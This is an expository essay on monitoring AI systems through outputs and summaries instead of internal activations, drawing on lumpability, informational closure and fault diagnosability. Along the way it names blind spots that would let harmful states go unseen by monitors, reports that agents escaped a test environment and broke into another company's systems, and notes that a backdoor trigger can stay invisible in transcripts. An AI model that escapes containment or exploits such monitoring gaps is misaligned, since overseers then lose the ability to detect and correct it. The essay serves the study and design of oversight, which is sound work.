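# Monitoring the Behaviour of a Learned System Instead of Its Internal Dynamics

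## What a monitor sees: internal state, outputs and summaries

A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour by fitting a large set of adjustable numbers to data, rather than from rules written by hand. Examples include spam filters, fraud detectors and chatbots, and most recent ones are neural networks. Engineers choose how such a system learns, but they have to find out afterwards what it has learned. They test it before release. Once it is running, they monitor it by repeatedly taking some measurement from it and acting when the measurement looks wrong.

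Ordinary software often crashes or prints an error when it breaks, but a learned system usually keeps running and makes bad decisions. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) say that such a system "fails silently" in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*. They ran seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly from banking, financial technology and e-commerce, and catalogued what the teams track. Six groups track a statistic of the model's predictions, such as the share of cases it labels positive, and four track a statistic of the actions that follow, such as how often the system steps in. The catalogue also includes missing inputs, run times and conversion rates, but it has no entry for the computation inside the model.

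So monitoring a system from the outside is already normal practice. Whether it is good enough depends on the harm in question, and we need some notation to pose that question properly.

### A state and its summary

The internal state x_t is everything inside the system at time t that affects what it does next. It changes according to a rule, x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t), where u_t is the input from outside at time t, such as a batch of training data or a customer's message. The system produces outputs y_t. A summary, z_t = f(x_t), is any quantity computed from the state or the outputs that keeps less detail than they do. The same formula covers summaries of outputs, provided x_t includes the record of what the system has already written. The hazard H is the specific harmful event or state that the monitor has to catch.

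The function f is a coarse-graining, which means that it groups many detailed states together and gives the whole group a single value. For example, a school class has an average mark of 60 if everybody scored 60, but also if half scored 90 and half scored 30. The average may be enough to compare two schools, but not to find out whether any pupil is failing.

### Three kinds of change

The symbol x_t can stand for different things. Suppose an online shop builds an assistant on top of a language model to answer customers and pay refunds.

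When the shop trains the assistant, it changes the assistant's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Their values after t training steps are x_t. The usual summary of training is the loss curve. To produce it, the training software periodically measures how badly the model predicts a set of examples, averages the errors and plots the result. An average loss of 0.20 over 10,000 examples could come from a loss of 0.20 on each of them, or from 0.10 on 9,900 of them and 10.1 on the other 100. Those 100 could be the conversations in which a customer tries to cheat.

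After release the weights stand still and the activations change. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the arithmetic for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each layer reads the list and adds its own results to it, so that after layer ℓ the list is

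h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (what attention adds) + (what a small feed-forward network adds).

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward network transforms each token's list of numbers separately. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The model uses the last list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

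The usual summary here is the transcript, the full sequence of tokens that the model has read and written. It includes the model's written reasoning and its tool calls, which are commands that act on other software, such as one that pays a refund. The transcript is far smaller than the internal state. For a conversation of 2,000 tokens, the transcript has 2,000 entries, while a model with 60 layers and lists of 5,000 numbers produces 600 million activations, even counting only one list per layer for each token.

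On a busy day the assistant may hold 100,000 conversations, many of them at once, and x_t then includes the state of all of them. Nobody reads that many transcripts, so the shop watches the flag rate, the share of conversations that an automatic check marks as suspicious. Some of the teams that Leest and colleagues interviewed use a fixed range for a similar figure, such as a positive share between 4% and 6%. This range would reveal a check that suddenly marks everything or nothing. But if the check begins to miss 300 frauds a day and marks 300 honest customers instead, the flag rate stays the same.

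### Monitors and their errors

A text monitor assesses a system from all or part of its transcript. It may be a small classifier or a second language model with instructions on what to look for. An activation monitor uses the system's activations while it runs. The most common type is a probe, a small classifier that engineers train on activations from examples they have labelled harmful or harmless. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient and sums the products to get a score.

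With the weights fixed, a model's activations are determined by its input tokens, so an ideal observer with the full input and the weights could work them out. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes this as I(Y; A | O) = 0, meaning that given everything that went into the model (O), the activations (A) carry no further information about the harmful event (Y). Real text monitors fall well short of that ideal, and they may not see the developer's instructions or the written reasoning. A probe can therefore still catch more than a text monitor, or catch the same for less money. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found probes about as good as medium-sized language-model monitors at a far lower cost, and left open whether some dangerous states show only in the activations.

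Either kind of monitor produces a score, and people commonly evaluate these scores in two ways. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

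An operator, however, needs a threshold above which the alarm goes off. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off, and the detection rate is the share of harmful cases that do. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator could accept, so an alarm can have a good AUROC and still be useless in practice. Gao reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 that caught none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-positive rate.

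Even a low false-positive rate can also produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of the shop's 100,000 conversations are fraudulent, and a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate catches 8 of them. The staff get about 1,000 false alarms along with the 8 real ones. The rate of false alarms also depends on what counts as one case. If the monitor scores each of ten messages in a harmless conversation, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, and the errors are independent, then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of harmless conversations will set it off. Gao shows that without independence, the figure can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Setting the threshold also takes data. To give 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 5%, Gao's method needs at least 59 independent harmless cases before any threshold qualifies, and those cases can't be used to estimate the detection rate.

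### What a substitute has to do

For a given hazard, a summary can replace the internal state if it meets these conditions:

1. The hazard shows in the summary.
2. Where early warning is wanted, the summary predicts its own future.
3. The sign comes early enough, and often enough, to act on.

Whether a harmful state shows in the summary depends on how f groups the states. If a harmful state and a harmless one always share a value of z_t, no rule that uses only z_t can separate them, even with a better classifier or more data. Usually the overlap is only partial. A request for a refund on a lost parcel reads the same from an honest customer and a dishonest one, but the dishonest one may contradict himself over a whole conversation. The error rates then measure how far the summary separates harmful states from harmless ones.

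The shop may also want to predict during training whether the assistant will pick up a bad habit over the next thousand steps. A flat loss curve helps with this only if the curve's past predicts its future as well as the weights' past would, a property called closure. A summary can describe the present accurately without having closure. It can also predict its own future very well but omit the hazard entirely, as a class average might.

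A monitor is useful only if it gives staff time to act before the harm becomes final. If a sign appears s minutes after the trouble starts, staff need r minutes to respond, and the harm becomes final after d minutes, then s + r must be less than d. If the shop holds every refund for an hour, a text monitor that reports within a minute leaves plenty of time. The quarterly accounts may show the same fraud more clearly, but long after the refunds have been paid. Signs must also be frequent enough to find. If one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong and the shop's reviewers read a random 1% of the day's 100,000 transcripts, they have roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing a bad one.

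A monitor doesn't have to predict harm that is already under way. When the assistant issues a refund command for an order that doesn't exist, the monitor has to recognise the command in the transcript and the shop has to stop the payment, so conditions 1 and 3 are enough. Prediction is needed when the harmful act is instant or irreversible, such as deleting the customer database, because d is then close to zero and any useful sign has to come before the act.

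### Who can look inside

An engineer with the full internal state could in principle check for the hazard directly, but few people have that access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as certain activations or the probability the model gave each token, and may allow further training on the evaluator's own data. White-box access covers the whole model, including all activations and the gradients used in training. Evaluators may also want source code, training data or the company's own test results. The literature calls this outside-the-box access.

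A company's own staff may have all of this, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access beyond black-box testing as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, as Charnock and colleagues note. Outsiders also mostly lacked access to the weights as they changed during training. Until recently, Apollo Research writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often tested only the final version, shortly before release.

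Companies have reasons to limit access. Token probabilities can be enough to work out details of a model's architecture, deeper access brings a risk of theft, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, on-site work and legal agreements can solve most of these problems. Events in 2026 cast some doubt on this view. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had six days and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved.

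Outside evaluators have since gained more access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as its own risk teams, though they cannot see the model architecture. OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November 2026, one of which, Goodfire, will analyse model internals, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Critics interviewed in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the OpenAI programme's scope is very narrow.

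Activations are hard to interpret even when a monitor has access to them, whereas outputs are at least in a form that people can read. Single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, a property researchers call polysemanticity. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by overlapping them, though Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis. They also warn that an analysis can find one real pathway behind a behaviour and miss others that produce it, and that the work takes a lot of computing and research time.

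Researchers were debating how much access auditors need well before the recent incidents. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that white-box methods allow far more scrutiny. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, since one test procedure then works across many designs and measures the system as people will use it. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient. The benefit of internal access seems to depend on the task. In simulated audits, Goyal and colleagues found that more queries and a larger auditing model helped more than deeper access when estimating unfairness between groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off one response as another.

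## When a summary predicts its own future

If a summary has closure, an auditor who sees only the summary can predict its future as well as one who sees the whole internal state. Mathematicians worked out when a summary has closure in simple random systems long before anyone monitored neural networks, and most of the surprising behaviour already appears in those systems.

### Merging the states of a Markov chain

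A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose an observer merges the states into blocks and records only which block the chain is in. This summary, z_t = f(x_t), usually isn't a Markov chain itself, because the current block doesn't identify the exact state, and earlier blocks may help narrow it down.

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains* covers two cases in which the record is again a Markov chain. A chain is strongly lumpable, for a given set of blocks, if the record is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities however the chain starts. This holds exactly when any two states in the same block have the same total probability of moving into each block. A chain is weakly lumpable if the record is a Markov chain for at least one choice of starting probabilities.

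*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which weak lumpability doesn't help a forecaster. The example is a chain with four states, where block A contains states 1 and 2, and block B contains states 3 and 4. From states 1 and 3 the chain moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from states 2 and 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the record of blocks looks like a series of fair coin tosses, so past blocks don't help predict the next one. But anyone who sees the current state can predict the next block with certainty, because states 1 and 3 always lead to A, and states 2 and 4 always lead to B. If B stands for harm, someone monitoring the internal state could always predict harm one step ahead, while someone monitoring only the blocks could do no better than chance.

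Nobody can check a summary for closure by studying the summary alone, because real coin tosses would produce the same kind of record with no hidden state behind it. The check requires some data on the internal state or a good argument about how the system works.

Weak lumpability also depends on how the chain starts. If the same chain always starts in state 1, the second block is certain to be A, and the coin tosses begin only after that. Restarting the system can therefore change the statistics of a weakly lumpable summary, while strong lumpability rules this out.

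### Two states that both look normal

Take a system with three states. A1 and A2 both look "normal" from outside, and B is the harm. The shop's assistant might be in A2 once a fraudster has persuaded it of something false, while its replies still read as they did before. The transition probabilities are:

| From | To A1 | To A2 | To B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
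| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the long run the chain spends about 89.7% of its steps in A1, 8.5% in A2 and 1.8% in B. An observer who knows only that the current report is "normal" should put the probability of harm on the next step at

(0.897 × 0.001 + 0.085 × 0.2) / (0.897 + 0.085) ≈ 1.8%.

This is right on average, yet it is never the true figure, which is 0.1% in A1 and 20% in A2.

A longer record helps surprisingly little. After each harm the chain returns to A1, so at that moment the observer knows the state exactly. Let r be the odds of A2 against A1, given the reports since then. At the first "normal" report r is 0, and each further one changes it to

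r′ = (0.019 + 0.8r) / 0.98.

The odds climb towards 0.019/0.18, or about 0.106, which corresponds to a 9.5% probability of A2. The estimated hazard is 0.001 + 0.199 × P(A2), and it develops like this:

| "Normal" reports in a row since the last harm | Estimated chance of harm on the next step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0.48% |
| 6 | 1.35% |
| 11 | 1.77% |
| 21 | 1.97% |
| No limit | 2.00% |

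A longer quiet spell gives the chain more time to enter A2, but if it had entered A2 long ago, harm would probably have followed by now. These two effects balance at 2%, so the observer's estimate is about the same after a thousand quiet reports as after fifty.

Suppose the operator halts the system whenever the hazard exceeds 5%. An operator who sees only the reports never halts it. One who can tell A1 from A2 halts it on reaching A2, and this would work very well. Nineteen out of twenty harms come through A2, and the chain spends five steps there on average before the harm, although one time in five it spends only one. There would be no false alarms, since A2 leads only to B.

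Now suppose both "normal" states have the same hazard. A1 stays put with probability 0.961, moves to A2 with 0.019 and to B with 0.02, while A2 stays put with 0.98 and moves to B with 0.02. The chain passes the test for strong lumpability, because each "normal" state has a 98% chance of another "normal" report and a 2% chance of harm. The hidden internal state no longer matters for this forecast, since the observer's estimate is 2% at every "normal" report and someone with full access would give the same figure.

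Nobody gets a useful warning in this version. Closure means that looking inside the system wouldn't improve the forecast. This can happen because the summary is very good or because the harm can't be predicted from any information about the system.

### Measuring the lost warning

Information theory gives a way to measure what a summary loses. The mutual information I(U; V) is the amount by which knowing U reduces the uncertainty about V. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Rosas and colleagues call a summary informationally closed if

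I(past Z; future Z) = I(past X; future Z),

where X is the sequence of internal states and Z the sequence of summary values. Anyone who has the past of X can compute the past of Z from it, so the right-hand side is never the smaller one. When the two sides differ, the gap is

I(past X; future Z) − I(past Z; future Z) = I(past X; future Z | past Z).

This is how much information about Z, in bits, the internal past would add for someone who already has the summary's entire past. If Z records harm, it is the amount of warning lost by monitoring only the summary.

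In the four-state chain, the loss is one bit per step, the most that a two-valued summary can lose. In the three-state chain with unequal hazards, the internal state carries about 0.058 bits of information about the next report, while the full record of past reports carries about 0.0013 bits, or about 2% as much. The loss of 0.057 bits is small compared with one bit, but harm is rare in this system, so the next report has only about 0.13 bits of uncertainty to begin with. With equal hazards, the loss is zero.

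However, predicting a closed summary's future may require its past values as well as its latest one. Suppose a system cycles through four states, a, b, c, d, and the observer merges a with b into block A and c with d into block B. The record then repeats the pattern AABB. Predicting the next block requires the latest two blocks, because a single A or B can be followed by either. Rosas and colleagues use this case to show that a summary can be informationally closed even if the chain isn't lumpable. A monitor that keeps only the latest reading could therefore miss a warning that its full log would contain.

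Mutual information also does not account for how hard anything is to compute. A complete transcript has perfect closure because an ideal observer could work out the activations from it, but real text monitors fall well short of this. Proving that a summary is closed shows that its past contains the warning, but finding that warning can still be very hard.

### Which internal differences matter

Informational closure compares two amounts of information. It doesn't directly show which internal differences the summary has dropped, or whether someone who wants to steer the summary would need to know them. To answer these questions, Rosas and colleagues use computational mechanics, a field that models a process by grouping its possible pasts according to what they imply about its future.

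Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form the process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine), the smallest model that predicts the process as well as its full past does. A summary of the process also has an ε-machine, based on the summary's own past.

They add the υ-machine (upsilon-machine), which groups pasts of the *internal state* by what they imply about the future of the *summary*. It keeps exactly the internal differences that matter for predicting the summary.

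With unequal hazards, the υ-machine of the three-state chain has three states, A1, A2 and B, because each gives a different forecast of the reports. The ε-machine of the reports has infinitely many states, one for every possible number of "normal" reports since the last harm, because the estimated hazard rises slightly with each one. An observer who threw away detail would therefore need a larger model to forecast as well as possible from the reports alone, and would still get worse forecasts. With equal hazards, both machines reduce to the same two states, "normal" and "harm".

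Rosas and colleagues call a summary causally closed when its ε-machine and υ-machine match state for state. They prove that this is equivalent to informational closure, which requires only that two amounts of information be equal. If the machines match, the amounts of information do too. The converse relies on the fact that merging two pasts with different forecasts always loses some information. Suppose the summary's past predicts as well as the internal past. Then the summary's causal states can't have merged any pasts that the υ-machine keeps apart, so each of them fits inside a single υ-state. They can't be finer than the υ-states either, because an ε-machine is by definition the smallest model that predicts as well as the summary's past allows, so the two sets of states coincide.

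A summary has a further property, computational closure, if merging states in the full system's ε-machine produces the summary's ε-machine. Causal closure guarantees this for summaries of the current state, z_t = f(x_t). Two internal pasts that give the same forecast for the whole system must also give the same forecast for anything computed from its state. The υ-machine is therefore a merged version of the full ε-machine, and under causal closure it is also the summary's ε-machine. An engineer can then simulate the summary by running this smaller machine without the full one.

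The converse does not hold. In the four-state chain, the record of coin tosses has an ε-machine with a single state. Merging all the states of any ε-machine produces a single-state machine, so the record is computationally closed. It still loses a full bit of information about what comes next at every step.

The restriction to summaries of the current state is also necessary. Suppose a system's states are independent coin tosses, and each toss is reported one step late. The system's ε-machine has one state, because past tosses don't help predict future ones. But the current toss determines the next report, so the report's υ-machine needs two states, which can't be obtained by merging states of the one-state ε-machine.

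These results connect to lumpability. Suppose a Markov chain has statistics that don't drift, can get from any state to any other, and has no fixed cycle length. If it is strongly lumpable, the summary is informationally closed. Conversely, if a summary is informationally closed and is itself a Markov chain, the original chain must be strongly lumpable. Rosas and colleagues extend the connection to systems that aren't Markov chains by using causal states in place of ordinary states. Researchers can then use existing algorithms for finding lumpable blocks to discover closed summaries.

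If the observer sees everything that affects the system, and the probabilities still hold when somebody intervenes, causal closure means that setting the summary gives as much control over its future as anyone could have. If the observer sees only part of the system, Rosas and colleagues say, causal closure means only that the summary predicts as well as the available data allow. For example, if an analyst's supposedly detailed data on the three-state chain omitted the difference between A1 and A2, the measured loss would be zero and the summary would look closed. An evaluator with grey-box access is in much the same position, and would have to intervene on the network itself to test the stronger claim about control.

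### A neural network with an exact summary

One of the cases that Rosas and colleagues work out is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. It has n neurons, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and it stores m patterns of ons and offs in the connections between them. If p_i^μ is the value of neuron i in pattern μ, the connection between neurons i and j has the strength

w_ij = (1/n) Σ_μ p_i^μ p_j^μ.

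At each step, neuron j receives the input h_j = Σ_i w_ij x_i and is on at the next step with probability (1 + tanh βh_j)/2, where β sets how sharply the neuron responds to its input.

The proposed summary is a list of m overlaps, one for each stored pattern: z^μ = (1/n) Σ_i p_i^μ x_i. An overlap is 1 if the network's current state matches the pattern exactly, −1 if it is the exact opposite, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. Putting the formula for the connections into the formula for the input gives

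h_j = Σ_μ p_j^μ z^μ.

Each neuron's next state depends only on the current overlaps, so the future overlaps do too, which makes the summary closed. For a network with 1,000 neurons and five patterns, the five current overlaps predict the future overlaps as well as the states of all 1,000 neurons would.

You can check this in a network of four neurons that stores the patterns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The states (1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1) both have overlaps of 0.5 with the first pattern and −0.5 with the second. In both states, the first two neurons receive an input of 0 and the last two an input of 1. With β = 1, each of the first two neurons has a 50% chance of being on at the next step, and each of the last two has an 88% chance, whichever of the two states the network was in.

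This works because the connections are computed only from the patterns. If someone stores a sixth pattern without telling the observer, the input to neuron j gains the term p_j⁶z⁶, and two states with the same five known overlaps can then develop differently. The observer's list still correctly describes the network's similarity to the known patterns, but it is no longer closed.

Other examples in the same paper are closed because of symmetry. In a model of gas molecules that hop between two chambers, the number of molecules in each chamber is closed because all the molecules behave alike. A trained neural network comes with neither a formula of this kind nor obvious interchangeable parts, so researchers would have to establish closure from data. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard for large systems, mainly because the ε-machines can be very large. Their theorems also assume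 that the system's statistics stay the same over time, so they do not apply directly to a network that is still in training.

### Closed but irrelevant

A summary can be perfectly closed and have nothing to do with the hazard. The simplest example is a constant, such as a status light that is always green. Its past predicts its future completely, so knowing the internal state doesn't improve the prediction. Pure noise is also closed. If part of a system produces random numbers that are independent of everything else, those numbers can't be predicted from their own past or from the internal state, so the loss is zero. Rosas and colleagues treat both cases as computationally trivial, since each has an ε-machine with a single state. Filtering out these cases doesn't solve the operator's problem, because the number of conversations an hour might have rich and closed dynamics and still give the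 shop no information about fraud.

The summary therefore has to be chosen with the hazard in mind from the start. *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (Geiger, 2022) surveys methods that do this. The analyst names a quantity of interest O and looks for the summary that carries the most information about it, for instance by maximising the mutual information I(O_{t+T}; Y_t), where Y_t is the current summary and T is how far ahead to forecast. The analyst must also limit the summary's size, because otherwise the best choice would always be the full state.

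For the three-state chain with unequal hazards, let O be whether harm occurs on the next step, and allow the summary two values. The natural choice, which separates "normal" from "harm", is the worst of the three possible groupings. The best one keeps A2 separate and merges A1 with B. It keeps over 99.9% of the available information, because harm on the next step is about equally unlikely from A1 and from B, where harm has just occurred and the chain is about to recover. This summary isn't closed, since the chain can enter A2 from A1 but not from B, though that hardly matters to an operator who wants one step of warning.

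So closure requires the best possible forecast of everything in the summary, including parts that don't matter for early warning, but it requires nothing about harms that the summary leaves out, which do matter. The relevant quantity for early warning is I(past X; future H | past Z), where H is the hazard. It can be close to zero for a summary that isn't closed, as it is here for one step ahead, and large for one that is.

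### Nearly closed summaries

Exact lumpability is very rare. Geiger notes that, for any fixed way of merging the states, the lumpable chains form a null set, so choosing transition probabilities at random would produce one with probability zero. Outside designed or highly symmetrical systems, we can realistically hope only for a summary that is nearly closed.

One way to measure how near it comes is

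H(Y₂ | Y₁) − H(Y₂ | X₁),

where H(U | V) is the uncertainty that remains about U once V is known. The expression compares a forecast from the current summary value with a forecast from the current internal state, and it is zero exactly when the chain is strongly lumpable. For the three-state chain with unequal hazards it comes to about 0.057 bits, almost the same as the loss with the full record, because the record adds so little. Geiger describes algorithms that search for the grouping with the smallest value, for example by starting from the full set of states and merging them step by step.

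Another approach uses the eigenvectors of the table of transition probabilities. An eigenvector assigns a number to each state, and applying the table to these numbers multiplies them all by the same factor. If a chain is lumpable into M blocks, M of its eigenvectors are constant within each block, so the analyst can merge states whose values in these eigenvectors are nearly equal. This works well when the chain moves often within groups of states and rarely between them, which is a case of fast and slow variables.

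A small measured loss is reassuring if the differences between merged states are small. Suppose two "normal" states have hazards of 1.9% and 2.1%, and the system spends equal time in each. Merging them produces a loss of about 0.00004 bits per step, and the operator's estimate of the hazard is off by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

But the measure is an average over all steps, weighted by how often each state occurs. Suppose the system enters a third "normal" state once in a million steps and has a 50% chance of causing harm from there. Merging that state into a block with a hazard of 2% adds about 0.000002 bits to the average loss, a twentieth of what the harmless merger adds. An algorithm that minimises the average loss would therefore merge the dangerous state before merging two states that hardly differ. For safety, the largest difference in hazard between any two merged states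 seems a better guide than the average, although it is harder to estimate for states that rarely occur.

### Smaller models that nobody can read

The theory described so far covers systems that run by themselves, but a deployed model constantly receives messages and other inputs. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) extends the theory to systems with inputs. It studies simulated worlds in which developers might test an AI agent before release. Detailed simulators take a lot of computation to run, so it would help to merge any simulator states that no agent could ever tell apart.

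Two states can merge if, for every action the agent can take, they give the same probabilities for each outcome and the same probabilities of moving into each merged group. Computer scientists call this bisimulation, and it is closely related to lumpability. An agent in the reduced simulator faces the same probabilities as before, however capable it is.

Bisimulation merges only states that behave identically, and this doesn't always produce the smallest simulator. Imagine four states that differ only in how often two actions, push and pull, succeed:

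| State | Push succeeds | Pull succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% |

No two states match, so none can be merged. Yet state 4 is redundant in a sense, since its figures equal those of state 1 minus those of state 2 plus those of state 3. A model could do without state 4 if it allowed a "probability" of −1 for being in state 2. *AI in a vat* shows that models with such negative weights can always be reduced to the smallest possible number of states and still give correct probabilities for every outcome. However, nobody can draw a random state from such a model and follow it through time, and the states have no clear meaning. The paper concludes that there is a basic trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

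Their alternative for people who want to understand what an agent could learn is the ε-transducer, the counterpart of an ε-machine for systems with inputs. It merges histories that give the same forecasts for every possible sequence of later actions. It is the smallest model whose state depends only on past events, and every other such model reduces to it. It may have more states than a model with negative weights, but each state stands for a definite set of histories with the same forecasts. Investigators may also want to run a simulator backwards from a bad outcome to its likely origins, which requires another property that many simulators lack.

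The trade-off means that a compressed description can predict well without being useful for monitoring. It could forecast the summary perfectly and still contain no single state that an auditor could identify as dangerous. How serious this is in practice remains open, because *AI in a vat* covers exact reproduction and leaves approximate models to future work. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) pursue both efficiency and transparency by splitting a large simulator into smaller interacting ones, each of which needs only the part of the history relevant to it.

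## What the output record reveals about the internal state

In the three-state example, even thousands of "normal" reports barely help an observer tell A1 from A2. In other systems, a short record of outputs is enough to work out the whole hidden state. Engineers have studied this difference since about 1960 because they often have to control a machine using only a few sensors.

### Recovering a state from its outputs

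The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the standard definition. A system is observable if someone who knows its rules can work out its starting state from a finite record of its outputs. For a linear system, with x_{t+1} = Ax_t and y_t = Cx_t, the first n outputs are

Cx_0, CAx_0, CA²x_0, …, CAⁿ⁻¹x_0,

where n is the number of variables in the state. The observer knows A and C, so these outputs are linear equations in which only x_0 is unknown. They have a single solution exactly when the matrix made by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, which means that the equations contain enough independent facts to fix all n variables. If the first n outputs aren't enough, later ones won't help.

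A cart rolling along a track at constant speed has a state with two variables, position and speed. If a sensor reports the position every second and the first two readings are 3 metres and 5 metres, the cart started at 3 metres and moves at 2 metres per second. This system is observable because the position readings determine both variables. If the sensor reports only the speed, every reading is the same and the observer never learns where the cart is.

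Whether that matters depends on the hazard. An operator can catch speeding with the speed sensor alone, but can't use it to prevent a crash into the wall at the end of the track. The test also assumes exact readings. If the cart moves at a millimetre per second and the position sensor rounds to the nearest metre, the reading can stay the same for up to 1,000 seconds.

### Faults that have to show

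A monitor usually needs much less than the full state, because it only has to establish whether something has gone wrong. Meera Sampath and colleagues developed a theory of this in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1995). A discrete-event system moves between states through separate events, and an observer sees only some of them. A fault is one of the unseen events.

*Uniform Strategies* (2012) informally defines a system as diagnosable if the observer eventually detects every fault. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) states that a system is not diagnosable if and only if, for every delay Δ, some run that continues for at least Δ steps after a fault has the same visible outputs as some fault-free run.

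Suppose a healthy assistant alternates between looking up an order (L) and replying to the customer (R). Just before any lookup it may silently suffer a fault, such as accepting a false claim. Here are two versions of what happens next:

| | Record before the fault | Record after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | L R L R … | L L L L … |
| System 2 | L R L R … | L R L R …, but any R may turn into U |

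U means the assistant opens an unrelated customer's account. System 1 is diagnosable because a healthy run never contains two lookups in a row. The second output after the fault therefore reveals it. System 2 is not diagnosable because a single U would expose the fault, but a U may never occur. However long one waits, some faulty run will have the same outputs as a healthy one.

To check a small system, an engineer can run two copies of it side by side, one faulty and one healthy, and allow only moves that keep their visible outputs the same. If the pair can keep repeating a loop of these moves, the fault can stay hidden forever. A system with 1,000 states has at most a million such pairs, which a computer can search easily. Nobody can list the states of a language model like this, so for language models we can use the theory mainly as a guide to what to look for.

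The definition also requires certainty, which an operator may not need. If each R in a faulty run of System 2 has a 10% chance of turning into U, the observer catches about 90% of faults within 22 rounds, since 0.9²² is about 0.1. But the observer can never detect a fault that leaves all the output probabilities unchanged, however long it waits.

### Whether the sign comes in time

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) distinguish systems that reveal errors immediately, within a fixed number of steps D, or eventually. In one example, a system may keep producing its normal output for any number of steps after an error before switching permanently to a different output. The observer eventually learns of every error, but the delay has no upper bound.

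An operator needs that deadline to check the condition s + r < d, that the sign and the response together come before the harm becomes final. If every step takes τ seconds, a system that reveals faults within D steps passes the test when

Dτ + r < d.

Suppose the assistant produces an output every 20 seconds and staff need 10 minutes to respond. System 1 shows the fault within 40 seconds, so staff can prevent any harm that takes 11 minutes or more to become final. In System 2, a round takes 40 seconds. If the harm becomes final 13 minutes after the fault, a sign of the fault has to appear within the first three minutes, which allows only four rounds, and staff catch only 34% of cases. With the same monitor, if software blocks the assistant one second after the sign, there is time for 19 rounds and the figure rises to 86%.

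Detecting a fault can also depend on knowing when events occurred. *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (2010) describes a system in which a fault followed by a visible event looks the same, apart from timing, as two harmless silent steps followed by that event. An observer can tell them apart only by using a clock, so the system isn't diagnosable without one. A log without timestamps can therefore hide a fault that the live output would have revealed.

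When d is close to zero, the operator has to predict the fault before it occurs. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) describes a method in which an observer lists every state that fits the record so far. A fault is certain to come only if every state on the list is an "indicator" state, from which a fault must follow within a finite number of steps. A single state that is not an indicator removes that certainty, so in practice early warnings have to rest on probabilities.

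### Why a full transcript fixes the activations

Standard transformers with fixed weights are unusually observable. The tokens determine the first layer's activations, which determine the second layer's, and so on to the top. Anyone with the weights and the full token record can therefore recompute every activation, apart from tiny rounding differences between runs.

Gao's identity therefore covers any future output Y, not just harmful events. If T is the transcript so far and A the activations, then

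I(A; Y | T) = 0,

even though the software picks tokens at random. The activations do not contain the random numbers for future tokens, and past choices are already in the transcript. The same identity holds if Y is a fact about the outside world, such as whether a customer is lying. If the conversation contains no clue to the lie, neither do the activations.

The argument assumes that the observer knows the weights. An outside evaluator usually doesn't, so the weights become part of the hidden state. Two assistants with different weights can write the same conversation and later behave differently. If one of them has a trigger that hasn't appeared yet, its run is faulty but has the same outputs as a healthy one. When the weights are unknown, activations can carry Shannon information that the text doesn't, because they also depend on the weights.

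### Information that a monitor can use

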